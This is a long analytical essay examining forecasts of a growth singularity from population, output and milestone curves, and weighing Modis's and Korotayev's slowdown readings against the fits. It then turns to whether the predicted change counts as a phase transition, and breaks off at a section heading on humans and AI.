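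Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off several regions from each other. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 they had. Eurasia and Africa had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. This evidence isn't conclusive, because there were only a few regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals, but it is a better test than anything the milestone lists offer.

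Kremer's loop gives a good reason to expect population growth to accelerate, but it gives an exponent of 1, close to the fitted 0.99, only under the simplest assumptions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes two complications that economists have since added. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output, and ideas may get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Either effect changes the exponent, and if the effects are strong enough, there is no singular year.

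The loop broke when more food stopped leading to more people. At first, population growth sped up as better medicine, sanitation and farming kept more children alive. Output then grew faster than people could multiply, so incomes rose, and parents who earned more, had more schooling and lived in cities chose to have fewer children. Kremer's own model allows for this, with population growth falling once incomes are high enough. Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026) quotes the biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster and Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, were both right about the past but wrong about the future.

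Even with unlimited food and no change in family size, population growth would have fallen behind the hyperbola before 2027. With 25 years left, the curve requires growth of 4 per cent a year, which doubles the population in about 12 years, and few populations have ever grown that fast through births alone. Ord argues that feedback loops in AI research can produce infinite growth only if the time each cycle takes shrinks towards zero. Population growth can't meet that condition because children must grow up before they can have children of their own.

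Ord also describes how the loop might resume. In some recent economic models, AI systems do the research, and the amount of research labour is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Better software then increases research labour without population growth. Under some assumptions about duplicated work and ideas becoming harder to find, growth is again hyperbolic. But this would be a new loop with its own constants, so its singular year can't be estimated from the past two thousand years of population figures.

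### Does output follow a hyperbola or a few jumps?

If more people also means more output per person, total output should accelerate faster than population. Korotayev finds that world output grew roughly as the square of population until 1973, following a curve of the form $C/(t^* - t)^2$. The economic historian Angus Maddison's output estimates give a singular year, $t^*$, of 2005. Rein Taagepera had calculated the same year from older figures in 1976. Output did not become infinite in 2005, and growth had slowed decades earlier. Bellina and colleagues note that 2005 is close to the 2008 financial crisis, and rightly call this a coincidence.

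Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same acceleration without a singular year. Hanson fits about two million years of estimated world output with three growth modes he calls hunting, farming and industry, each with a constant doubling time. Output doubled about every 200,000 years in the hunting mode and about every 900 years in the farming mode. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over, and each new mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before.

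On a graph, a few exponentials in a row can look much like a hyperbola, but they imply a different future. The current growth mode could continue at the same rate for a long time, or a faster one could replace it. Hanson thinks the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode, in which output might double in days, will begin within the next century. Such an economy would meet most definitions of a technological singularity, although its output would still be finite at every date. The evidence is weak because he has only two past transitions to go on, which are too few to predict whether the next will come in 2040, in 2140 or not at all.

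David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) keeps the accelerating curve but adds chance. In his model, each period brings random shocks, such as plagues or lucky inventions, and their effects persist because a larger economy grows faster. The model produces many possible futures instead of a single curve. When it is fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, output almost inevitably explodes, but the possible dates spread over decades, with a median of 2047.

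Roodman does not take the infinity literally, noting that it contradicts the laws of physics. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up, the explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the human system is unstable, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that growth will take off in 2047. Growth was also faster during the industrial revolution than the model predicts from earlier data, and slower in recent decades. If the model's shocks were random, several errors in a row should not be in the same direction.

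Ben Garfinkel (2020) questions the data behind all these curves in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Estimates of population and output before about 1500 are largely guesswork, too poor to show whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or jumped twice, with farming and then with industry, and stayed fairly steady in between. Most of the visible acceleration comes from the industrial revolution, so a hyperbola fitted to the whole series presents the effect of one event as a general pattern spanning ten thousand years.

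The estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Korotayev uses for the years 1000 to 1950, support him on this. They show world population more than tripling in the thousand years before year 1, from about 50 to 170 million, and then growing by little more than half in the next thousand, to 265 million. Under the rounded formula, it should have grown by half in the first period and doubled in the second. Either the estimates are badly wrong or growth slowed for a very long time, and neither possibility supports the hyperbola.

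Garfinkel's objection makes the hyperbola's close fit over ten thousand years much weaker evidence, because the early data are mostly other people's guesses. The hyperbola could still be right. Kremer's theory gives a reason for growth to accelerate, whereas Hanson's fit doesn't explain why a new growth mode would ever begin.

### What happens when the data change

Bellina and colleagues fitted hyperbolas to newer data and got a singular year of 2084 for world population from 1000 to 2020, and 2048 for world output up to 2018, each with a margin of less than a year. Their population date is 57 years later than the 1960 estimate, so these margins measure only how closely one curve fits one set of data.

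On a hyperbola, the annual growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until the population becomes infinite. A population that becomes infinite in 2084 should therefore have been growing by about 1.6 per cent a year in 2020. Bellina and colleagues put the real increase at about 75 million people a year, or 1 per cent, so their curve was already growing much too fast in 2020, the year to which they anchored it.

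The date for output has a worse problem. The preprint gives world output in 2018 as 3.4 million billion dollars, about 30 times the real figure. Dividing 3.4 million by the 169 countries in the data gives about 20,000, a plausible average income per person in dollars. Bellina and colleagues seem to have added up each country's income per person instead of its total output. If so, Luxembourg adds more to the sum than India does, and the sum rises partly because more countries enter the data over time.

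The curve also doesn't match recent growth. For a curve of the form $C/(t^* - t)^2$, the growth rate is two divided by the years left until $t^*$, so a singular year of 2048 implies growth of about 7 per cent in 2018. The preprint quotes an actual rate of about 3 per cent and finds a good match only because its check leaves out the factor of 2.

The two dates are also inconsistent with each other. Bellina and colleagues assume that output is proportional to the square of population. If so, both must become infinite in the same year, but their fits put the dates 36 years apart.

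They illustrate how unreliable such dates are with a story from von Foerster's paper. As they tell it, Charlemagne would have predicted the singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon only 30. But the original says Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday *to within* 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster and colleagues were boasting that the forecast gets more accurate as the date approaches.

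They don't show their calculation, but anyone can try a crude version by drawing a hyperbola through two population figures. If the population is $N_1$ in year $t_1$ and $N_2$ in year $t_2$, the curve becomes infinite at

$$t^* = \frac{N_2 t_2 - N_1 t_1}{N_2 - N_1}$$

The table uses McEvedy and Jones's estimates up to 1900 and modern figures after that.

| Forecaster | Population in millions | Singular year |
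|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | 170 in year 1, 220 in 800 | about 3520 |
| Elizabeth I | 265 in 1000, 545 in 1600 | about 2170 |
| Napoleon | 425 in 1500, 900 in 1800 | about 2070 |
| Von Foerster | 1,625 in 1900, 3,000 in 1960 | about 2030 |
| Someone in 2026 | 5,300 in 1990, 8,300 in 2026 | about 2090 |

The dates predicted from population figures for Elizabeth's and Napoleon's times are about as close to 2027 as von Foerster claimed, but the date for Charlemagne's time misses by nearly 1,500 years. The figures come from modern historians, and none of the three rulers had anything like them. From 1600 to 1960, the predicted dates converge towards 2030, as they should if population was growing hyperbolically then. After 1960, the predicted date gets later, and it will keep doing so as growth slows.

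### The agreement near 2027

Korotayev attributes the close match of the dates largely to coincidence, but he denies that the shared hyperbolic shape is accidental. He relies on calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew by a similar factor, about 2.8 on average, between each of Panov's revolutions and the next. The gaps between the revolutions shrink by nearly the same factor, 2.67. If population grows hyperbolically and multiplies by the same factor between revolutions, the rate of revolutions must also follow a hyperbola with the same singular year.

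The mathematics is right, but the average hides large differences between periods. In McEvedy and Jones's estimates, population grew roughly eightfold between Panov's urban revolution, around 3500 BCE, and the age of empires and philosophers, around 650 BCE. It then only slightly more than doubled by the start of the Middle Ages, and did so again by 1500. These estimates do not fit a law that requires population to grow by the same factor each time.

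In his slides, Korotayev also reports a correlation of 0.997 between world population and the rate of milestones in human history. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two curves that rise towards nearly the same year correlate almost perfectly, whatever causes them. The comparison also includes so few milestones that the last two or three determine most of the result.

Bellina and colleagues object that population and milestones come from different processes. This is easiest to see by comparing their totals. The number of people grows as $1/(t^* - t)$, while the total number of milestones grows only as a logarithm.

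Korotayev has the better answer on this point. In Kremer's theory, the number of inventors determines the *rate* of invention, so the rate of milestones should be compared with the number of people. Bellina and colleagues' pair model of population growth is also doubtful as demography, since having more potential partners available doesn't lead couples to have more children. The objection is stronger for the time before humans. Human population can't have set the pace of the Cambrian explosion or the spread of mammals, so even if Kremer is right, his feedback loop covers only the last part of a curve that supposedly runs for four billion years.

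Population and technology have probably been connected throughout human history, so it is unsurprising that they accelerated together. But the population date still doesn't independently confirm the milestone date. If population drove the milestones, the slowdown in population growth since the 1970s should have slowed them too, and the milestone curve can't be trusted to continue to 2029. If it didn't, the two curves are unrelated and their dates match by coincidence.

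The match is also less impressive alongside the dates that don't match. Korotayev's curve for output gives 2005, and a formula on one of his slides that closely fits the growth of the world's urban population gives 2047. The later refit for population gives 2084. With this many series and fitting methods, some pair of dates will be close together. For example, Roodman's median of 2047 for world output is only a year from Bellina and colleagues' 2048, even though theirs probably doesn't measure world output.

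## The same dates read as a slowdown

Modis, who compiled one of the milestone lists, thinks milestones will soon start to arrive further and further apart. Korotayev, who calculated singularity dates of 2027 and 2029 from such lists, thinks the acceleration ended decades ago.

### Modis's bell curve

Modis treats all milestones as equally important, so the complexity that milestone number $i$ adds depends only on the gap after it:

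$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

Here $\Delta C_i$ is the added complexity, $\Delta T_i$ is the gap in years, and $I$ is the shared importance, in arbitrary units. With $I = 1$, his values equal Korotayev's macrodevelopment rates.

Modis infers the complexity of a milestone, such as the cell or the steam engine, from the wait for the next one rather than measuring it directly, so his figure for an old event can change when something new happens. For example, when AI arrived earlier than he had forecast, he raised his complexity figure for the 1995 internet milestone.

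Modis fits two curves to these values, plotted against the number of the milestone. On the exponential, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before. On the logistic, the running total levels off at a ceiling $M$, so the contributions of single milestones rise and fall in a bell shape:

$$\Delta C(x) = \frac{M\alpha}{\left(1+e^{-\alpha(x-x_0)}\right)\left(1+e^{\alpha(x-x_0)}\right)}$$

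Here $x$ is the number of the milestone, $x_0$ is the position of the peak and $\alpha$ sets how steep the bell is. In the 2002 study the peak fell on the latest milestone, the internet and the human genome. Twenty years later Modis reprinted these results with the dates that follow from each curve:

| Milestones after the internet | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2009 | 2033 |
| 2nd | 2015 | 2078 |
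| 3rd | 2018 | 2146 |
| 4th | 2020 | 2270 |
| 5th | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis had several reasons for preferring the logistic. In 2002 he called the exponential's outcome absurd, since change would eventually come faster than people could notice it. He has also argued that complexity spreads like a population of rabbits. A complex organism creates niches for others, but a network with too many connections becomes unable to adapt, so growth has to level off. This is a reason to expect an eventual ceiling, but it doesn't help locate it.

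The evidence for a ceiling near the present came from a single gap, the 45 years between the 1950 and 1995 milestones on Modis's list. To stay on the exponential, the milestone after 1950 had to arrive around 1979. The personal computer, which Schmidhuber counts as a milestone, went on sale in the late 1970s. Adding it at 1977 would split the 45-year gap, and the gaps since 1900 would be 50, 27 and 18 years, with no sign of a peak.

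The later dates in the logistic column mostly repeat the past gaps in reverse order. The forecast gaps after 2033 are 45, 68, 124 and 245 years. The actual gaps, counted back from the internet, were 45, 50, 125 and 314 years. They are similar because a logistic bell is symmetric, so once the peak is set, the left half determines the right half. A lopsided S-curve could fit the same history and give quite different dates after the peak.

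### AI arrives ten years early

The exponential required five new milestones by 2021, and Modis had seen none that he thought comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. This counts against that particular exponential, although Modis himself decided what was comparable.

He then accepted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, 28 years after the internet. The logistic forecast for this gap was 38 years and the exponential forecast was 14, so the actual gap is somewhat closer to the logistic. It is much shorter than the previous gap of 45 years, which means the pace rose by more than half after his curve had peaked.

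For his 2025 paper, Modis dropped everything before humans tamed fire, which he now dates to 700,000 years ago, and merged 128 events into 14 milestones. The events come mainly from Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list, a list of Modis's own, and 25 events that ChatGPT supplied and he checked. The new bell curve puts the next milestone at 2050 or 2052, depending on whether he uses all the events or only the major ones, and the one after that at 2085 or 2092.

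In the 2002 result, the curve's peak fell exactly on the internet, and now it falls about three quarters of the way from the internet to AI. Modis considers the two results compatible because the shift is less than one milestone. But both times the peak was right beside the newest entry on the list. That could be because humanity is at the top of the curve, or because the curve's shape adjusts to fit the last gap or two, whatever their size.

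Modis reports an $R^2$ of 0.985 for the new fit but doesn't compare it with an exponential this time. An exponential fitted to his 13 gaps by ordinary least squares has an $R^2$ of 0.98, uses one fewer adjustable constant, and puts the next milestone at about 2040.

The bell curve fits the earliest gap on the list better than this exponential does. That gap is 433,000 years, and the bell curve gives about 155,000 while the exponential gives only about 9,000. The difference has little effect on the ordinary least-squares fit or its $R^2$, because all the early values are close to zero on Modis's scale. Fitting an exponential on a logarithmic scale gives the early gaps more weight, but it then predicts only 31 and 13 years for the last two gaps, which were really 44 and 28. Those two long gaps are the best evidence for a slowdown in his data. The logarithmic fit puts the next milestone at about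 2029, so three reasonable fits to the same 13 numbers give dates spread over more than 20 years.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a 2012 book chapter, Modis also suggested, like Schmidhuber, that the acceleration may be an illusion because people remember recent events better. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list, but he wondered whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years.

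He now thinks the problem is small, because events of the highest importance should survive in memory, and because his forecast depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything so important. The second point answers the objection but leaves very little data to test the bell curve, since six milestones have only five gaps between them and the curve has three adjustable constants.

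The forecast also doesn't specify what will happen. Modis had suggested a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology along with a landing on Mars for 2033, and teleportation or the creation of life for 2078. He noted that some scientists might prefer Boyer's forecasts of devastation and extinction for those dates.

### Coffee, cream and entropy

Modis has a more theoretical argument for the bell shape, based on entropy, which he defines as the information needed to describe a system fully. He defines complexity as the system's capacity to take in information at a given time, or roughly how hard it is to describe what is interesting about it.

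His main example is a cup of coffee with cream, which Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette simulated on a computer. At first the cream sits on top of the coffee. The cup is orderly and easy to describe, so both entropy and complexity are low. Once the two have mixed completely, entropy is at its maximum, but the cup is easy to describe again because it is the same everywhere. Complexity is highest in between, when the cream forms swirls and tendrils. Modis concludes that entropy $S$ follows an S-curve and that complexity is its rate of growth:

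$$C = \frac{dS}{dt}$$

Complexity therefore peaks at the S-curve's inflection point and then falls.

This is a fair description of the coffee, but it conflicts with his definition for the milestones, where $\Delta C$ is the complexity that each milestone *adds*. Every gap is a positive number of years, so every milestone adds something and the total can never fall. Modis gets a decline by relabeling the total as entropy and the additions as complexity. His forecast for 2050 is that the next milestone will add less than AI did, which would leave the world more complex than it is today.

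The second law of thermodynamics also gives no clear reason to put the peak near the year 2000. Under that law, entropy rises in a closed system, and the coffee cup is roughly closed. But the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat, so complicated structures can keep forming here for as long as the sun shines. Modis acknowledges that the world of the milestones is an open system. He finds rough support in the age of the sun, which is about halfway through its life, but an error of 1 per cent in the sun's lifetime is around 100 million years, so a peak in cosmic complexity could fall in the age of the dinosaurs or long after humans are gone.

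He also recommends slowing down to enjoy more complexity for longer, because a study he wrote with Alain Debecker found that in logistic curves a lower growth rate goes with a higher ceiling. But that study was about the uncertainties in fitting S-curves. If the data are ambiguous, a slow curve with a high ceiling and a fast curve with a low one may fit equally well. It doesn't follow that slowing a real process will raise its ceiling.

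### Korotayev's turning point

Korotayev accepts that a hyperbola fits the past but doesn't believe the curve will continue to the singular year. He compares it to world population, which followed a hyperbola for centuries but departed from it in the early 1970s, some 55 years before its own singular year. In his view, von Foerster had discovered that a long acceleration was about to give way to a slowdown. Korotayev expects the same of the milestone curve and sees "all grounds to maintain" that its slowdown has already begun.

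Korotayev dates the turn from acceleration to slowdown to about 1973, when the growth of world output also fell behind its earlier trend. Sergey Grinchenko, a Russian researcher using a different method and series of milestones, had calculated a singular year of 1981 and treated everything since as a slowdown. Korotayev also points out that Panov began to study the slowing growth of science and technology soon after calculating his own singular year of 2004. Nazaretyan cites Panov in support of a singularity in the middle of this century but doesn't mention his later study of the slowdown.

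Korotayev's evidence for a turn to a slowdown comes almost entirely from population, output and studies of innovation. The milestone lists provide little evidence because each has only one entry after 1973. His case therefore depends on how closely milestones follow population.

In an appendix, Korotayev argues that the rate of milestones is proportional to the number of people. Dividing his population formula by his formula for Panov's list gives the proportion:

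$$\text{milestones per year} = \frac{\text{population in millions}}{114{,}000}$$

With the 3.9 billion people of 1973, this gives one milestone about every 29 years. With today's 8.3 billion it gives one every 14 years, and with the 10.3 billion that the UN expects at the peak, one every 11 years. Population growth has slowed a great deal since 1973, but the population has more than doubled, so the pace of milestones should have too. If the proportion still holds, the acceleration has weakened but the pace is the fastest in history, and the pace would decline only when the population does. The slowdown in the *pace* of global evolution that Korotayev predicts would therefore need some cause besides slower population growth.

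Modis makes a similar link but ties complexity to the *growth* of population. By his fit, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his complexity curve does. That is roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. But Kremer's theory depends on the number of living inventors, which still rises when a population grows by less each year.

*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* gives less weight to slowing population growth as a sign of a general slowdown. It suggests that hyperbolic growth may have moved from the number of people to "human potential", since better technology can now improve lives instead of increasing the population. As an example of growth that is still faster than exponential, it cites the speed of transmitting information over the past two centuries. The suggestion is plausible, but human potential has no agreed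 unit, so a defender of hyperbolic growth could always claim that the growth has moved to something nobody has measured yet.

Counting only technology gives a later date. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Worldwide Long-Term Technology Growth* (2020), Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev examine technological transitions over the last 40,000 years. A hyperbola again fits closely, but its singular year falls in the early 22nd century, at least 70 years after the one for the Modis-Kurzweil list. They too expect a slowdown rather than an explosion. The date depends heavily on which transitions people count, even when they agree on the curve's shape and meaning.

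### LePoire's steps within steps

David LePoire, a Big Historian who has worked with both Panov and Korotayev, models the acceleration with S-curves. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* divides evolution into three phases by how they process information: life uses genes, humans use brains, and civilisation uses writing. LePoire (2023) then divides each phase into six smaller steps.

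*Exploration of Historical Transitions with Simple Analogies and Empirical Event Rates* dates the six steps of the last phase to about 15,000, 5,000, 1,500, 500, 150 and 50 years ago. The steps run from early farming through the first civilisations, markets, capitalism and industry to a phase of "sustainability". Each lasts about a third as long as the one before, and the same factor of three is supposed to roughly fit biological evolution.

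Six steps shorten the timescale by a factor of $3^6$, or 729. If life began 4 billion years ago, six steps put the beginning of the human phase at 5.5 million years ago, and six more put the beginning of civilisation at 7,500 years ago. Both dates are about right, but this is Panov's geometric series again, with a ratio of 3 instead of 2.67, so the match is not new evidence.

LePoire expects a slowdown because S-curves have two halves. Korotayev quotes him as saying that only half of the discoveries have been made at the inflection point of a learning curve, so three phases before it suggest three more after it. LePoire expects the next phase to bring humans enhanced by biotechnology and computers. But if the second half mirrored the first, this next phase would last thousands of years, the following one millions and the last one billions, periods too long for anyone to check the law.

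The history of physics is a smaller and better example. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* describes how discoveries in each area of fundamental physics, such as mechanics or nuclear physics, followed an S-curve. Together, the areas formed a larger S-curve, which was steepest in the early and middle 20th century, with relativity and quantum mechanics. Since then, new discoveries have become harder and more expensive. But some physicists had also expected discoveries to end before relativity and quantum mechanics arrived. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve to physics at that time would have mistaken the end of one area for the end of the whole subject.

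The paper's title refers to experiments in which physicists brought two pieces of plutonium as close together as they dared. LePoire asks what determines how near a society gets to its singular year before it turns away, and he looks for an answer by imagining histories with different energy supplies.

He thinks that history without coal and oil would have differed little until the late 19th century, because wood supplied more energy than coal until then. Railways and electricity would still have arrived, powered by wood and water. Then wood would have run short, and aeroplanes, artificial fertiliser and computers would have come much later or not at all. He probably dates the divergence too late, since Britain, where the industrial revolution began, already got most of its energy from coal by 1800. In a world that switched early to cheap and safe nuclear power, the acceleration might have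 continued until closer to the singular year. It might also have stopped when it did, if the limit is how fast people and institutions can adapt to new technology.

LePoire acknowledges the argument's weak point, that complexity is "not well defined or measured". He uses energy as a rough substitute, since complex systems generally need more of it, but notes that a human brain runs on only about 20 watts. He also doesn't think a slowdown would be bad, because companies and governments would have more time to test new technologies and deal with their side effects.

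### Whether the curve can date its own end

Kurzweil replies to such arguments that a new S-curve replaces each exhausted one. This reply works well against forecasts that extend a single technology. Lahoz-Beltra (2014) argues in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* that the internet will use all the world's electricity by about 2062, which would rule out a singularity with current computers. He assumes that stored information doubles every two years, but his figures for electricity rise in a straight line, from 2 per cent of world supply to 66 per cent in 2045 and 100 per cent in 2062. If electricity use had doubled along with the information, the internet would have needed the whole supply by about 2025. It didn't, largely because computers became far more efficient. Lahoz-Beltra acknowledges that a new kind of computer could remove the obstacle.

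The reply is less effective against Modis, because his curve already covers the whole succession of technologies, from fire to AI. A new technology replacing an old one is just the next milestone on his list. Kurzweil would have to show that the successors will keep arriving faster, and Modis that something limits the series as a whole, but neither has done so.

Bellina and colleagues object to reading a slowdown into the singular year, which they call "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". They agree that a finite world makes some deceleration likely. But the equations behind the hyperbola contain no resources, energy or other limits, so fitting them to data can't show when a limit will take effect.

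A simple calculation supports them. Rounded off, Korotayev's formula for the Modis-Kurzweil list is $2/(2029 - t)$. Suppose that there is a fastest pace of change that people can sustain, and that evolution follows the curve until it reaches this pace:

| Fastest sustainable pace | Year when the curve reaches it |
|---|---|
| one milestone every 50 years | 1929 |
| one every 25 years | 1979 |
| one every 10 years | 2009 |
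| one every year | 2027 |

The singular year is 2029 in every row, but the date of the turn varies by almost a century. A forecaster has to know the limit to date the turn, and has to estimate that limit from evidence about energy, population or research, not from the curve.

Korotayev's turn in 1973 corresponds to a limit of one milestone every 28 years. The gap between the internet and AI on Modis's latest list is also 28 years, which slightly supports Korotayev, though it is only one gap. If the pace stayed there, the next milestone would come in 2051. Modis's bell curve gives the same date, so a milestone that year would not show whether the pace was falling or had only stopped rising. The forecasts first differ on the following milestone, which would come in about 2079 at a steady pace and between 2085 and 2092 on the bell curve.

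## Whether the predicted change is a phase transition

Authors often call the coming event a phase transition, even when they disagree about whether change will speed up or slow down. The term has an exact meaning in physics, and physicists can predict many phase transitions reliably. If evolution were heading for one, the forecast would have a physical basis that a fitted curve lacks.

### What happens when water freezes

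Water cooled from 20°C to 1°C stays liquid, but at 0°C, under normal air pressure, it starts turning into ice. In physicists' description of this change, the control quantity is the temperature, which the surroundings set, and the critical value is 0°C. The order parameter measures how the material is arranged, in this case how regularly the molecules line up in a crystal. It is zero in the liquid and jumps to a definite value in the ice.

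The jump happens because a material at a given temperature and pressure settles into the state with the lowest free energy. That state is ice below 0°C and water above it. At 0°C the two have equal free energy, so ice and water can coexist.

Predicting when a pond will freeze requires a weather forecast and the critical value of the temperature, which comes from experiments. Counting events in the pond would not help, because they don't become more frequent as the water approaches 0°C.

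Some other phase transitions are preceded by a rise that looks like the milestone curve. As hot iron cools towards about 770°C, below which it can stay magnetised by itself, its response to a magnet grows roughly as $1/(T - T_c)$, where $T$ is the temperature and $T_c$ is the critical temperature. This is a hyperbola with temperature in place of time. But physicists can heat and cool the iron repeatedly and measure the same property each time. They can't do this with the milestone curve, because it plots different events against time, which can't be reversed. A bouncing ball also produces a hyperbola, so the shape alone can't identify a phase transition.

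### Crisis and reorganisation

*Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase* describes Panov's list as a "sequence of phase transitions (revolutions)". In this usage, every milestone is a phase transition, and the singular year is the date by which infinitely many of them would have occurred. This differs from claiming that one phase transition will happen in the singular year.

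For Panov and Nazaretyan, each revolution starts with a crisis in which the dominant form of life or society creates a problem it can't solve. A previously marginal form then takes over and builds a more complex order. The best example on Panov's list is the oxygen crisis. Microbes released oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time, and organisms that could use it then spread. The amount of oxygen could serve as a control quantity, and the share of life that breathes oxygen as an order parameter.

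The other entries would need different control quantities. Oxygen doesn't explain the industrial revolution, and the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was a sudden external shock rather than a gradual change in some quantity. If a different quantity reaches a different threshold each time, there is no obvious reason for the dates to form a single series.

Nazaretyan's idea of techno-humanitarian balance offers a more general candidate for the control quantity in human history. The idea is that the more powerful a society's technology, the stronger the cultural restraints it needs to avoid destroying itself. The control quantity could then be the gap between power and restraint. Using this gap like a temperature would require measuring weapons and self-restraint on a common scale and knowing how large a gap a society can survive. But Nazaretyan estimates the date of the predicted change from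 the curve of past transitions, not from this gap. He calls the event a "polyfurcation", a point from which several futures branch off.

Andrei Kirilyuk, a physicist in Kyiv, offers much more mathematics. In *Towards Sustainable Future by Transition to the Next Level Civilisation*, Kirilyuk (2005) calls the coming change a "generalised phase transition" and says it is already very close. His theory is his own and far from mainstream physics. It holds that a system has a fixed total complexity, part of it hidden and part unfolded, and that development converts the hidden part into the unfolded part. Once a level of complexity is used up, the system either decays or jumps to a higher level. The hidden remainder could be the control quantity, with zero as its critical value. But complexity in this theory depends on the number of "realisations", the incompatible states that a system keeps switching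 between, and it is hard to see how anyone could count those for a civilisation.

Other Big Historians use "phase transition" more loosely. One chapter in a 2026 collection, listed by HSE University, divides the period of human origins at "complexity jumps", which it treats as phase transitions. That is a reasonable way to divide history, but "phase transition" then means little more than "milestone".

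### Panov's post-singular civilisations

Panov (2015), in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, asks what could come after the singular year. He treats that year as a border that a civilisation reaches in a general crisis, and he argues that how the civilisation crosses it determines what it is like afterwards. Its development then becomes "intensive", economists' term for growth that comes from using resources better instead of using more of them. He thinks some features of such civilisations could make them highly communicative. These civilisations might together form a "galactic cultural field", which Earth could eventually join.

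Panov came to this subject through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. *Singularity of Evolution and Post-singular Development in the Big History Perspective* starts from the Fermi paradox: if intelligent life is normal and its technology advances at least as fast as ours, the galaxy should be full of civilisations that we could see. A change of course at the singular year might explain why no civilisation has filled the galaxy, because the survivors would have stopped expanding. But if the survivors also want to communicate, the lack of signals becomes harder to explain. Perhaps very few survive, or astronomers have not yet searched enough of the sky.

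Physicists can describe ice because they have observed it, but nobody has observed a civilisation that has passed its singular year. Any description of the order beyond Panov's border is therefore a guess, and it provides no evidence about when Earth will reach that border.

### A thermodynamics of evolution

*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) uses "phase transition" in the strict physical sense. It treats evolution as a kind of learning, in which natural selection gradually makes organisms better at predicting their environment, and defines biological counterparts of thermodynamic quantities.

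Evolutionary temperature, $T$, measures how much chance affects evolution. It is high in small populations, where bad luck can eliminate a useful gene, and it rises with frequent mutations and an erratic environment. Evolutionary potential, $\mu$, is the work needed to make one more feature adaptable, measured, for example, by the number of mutations. The grand potential, $\Omega$, is calculated from $T$ and $\mu$ and plays the same role as free energy does for water and ice.

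Life begins, in this theory, when a collection of molecules can equally well be described as a collection of organisms:

$$\Omega_p(\mathcal{T}_0, M_0) = \Omega_b(T_0, \mu_0)$$

The left side describes the molecules, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the physical temperature and $M$ is the chemical potential, the energy needed to add one molecule. The right side describes the organisms. The units do better by staying independent at higher temperatures and by sharing at lower ones. The theory therefore has a control quantity and a critical value. Its closest equivalent to an order parameter is a new set of core features, such as essential genes, that all the organisms share and that hardly change afterwards.

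Of these frameworks, only this one comes close to the physical definition, but no one has yet tied it to measurements. Vanchurin and colleagues give no number for the critical temperature. They chose their formula for the organisms as an illustration, and the relations between the physical and biological quantities to show how the two could match. They call the theory "highly abstract" and say it needs testing against data. Some of its predictions do roughly agree with observation. For example, bacteria in soil, a varied environment, typically have more genes than bacteria in seawater.

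The theory doesn't predict when any future transition will happen. Vanchurin and colleagues work through only one transition, the origin of life, and argue that later ones, such as the first cells with nuclei, follow the same scheme "in principle". The condition for a transition doesn't include time, so to predict when the next one will happen, somebody would have to find its critical temperature and forecast how the evolutionary temperature will change, as with the pond.

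It also gives little support to the milestone lists. Vanchurin and colleagues also count the spread of each beneficial mutation through a population as a phase transition, though a much smaller one. Their definition would therefore give vastly more phase transitions than the 20 or 27 on the lists.

Their transitions to higher organisation also require fairly low evolutionary temperatures, so that chance doesn't destroy the new order. At very high temperatures, harmful mutations can accumulate and complexity can collapse. Panov and Kirilyuk, by contrast, expect a higher order to emerge from growing instability. Social turmoil isn't the same as evolutionary temperature, so the two views can both be right, but this physics gives no reason to think that mounting crises lead to higher organisation.

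### Major transitions as biologists define them

Vanchurin and colleagues want to explain the biological transitions that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In the clearest cases, units that used to reproduce independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged to form the cell with a nucleus, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed.

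Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted changes in how living things store and pass on information among the major transitions, and they regarded humans as the product of a major transition. Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) separates such changes from transitions in individuality, which also create a new unit for natural selection to act on. Writing, for instance, changed how people pass on information, but people still reproduce as individuals.

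This definition is much stricter than any criterion the milestone compilers used. On the Modis-Kurzweil list, only the first cells with nuclei and the first multicellular life clearly meet it, and two dates are too few to show whether transitions are accelerating. Multicellular life also evolved separately in animals, plants, fungi and several kinds of algae, so that entry combines several transitions with different dates.

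Biologists disagree about whether humans have already gone through such a transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes Andersson and Czárán's proposal that a closed group of humans and its distinctive culture form a higher-level organism, which they call a "sociont". They date its emergence to more than 500,000 years ago, and possibly as much as two million. Rainey places the human transition in the future. The theory can't predict the next transition to within a few decades when it leaves this much doubt about whether one has already happened.

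### Whether humans and AI could become one individual

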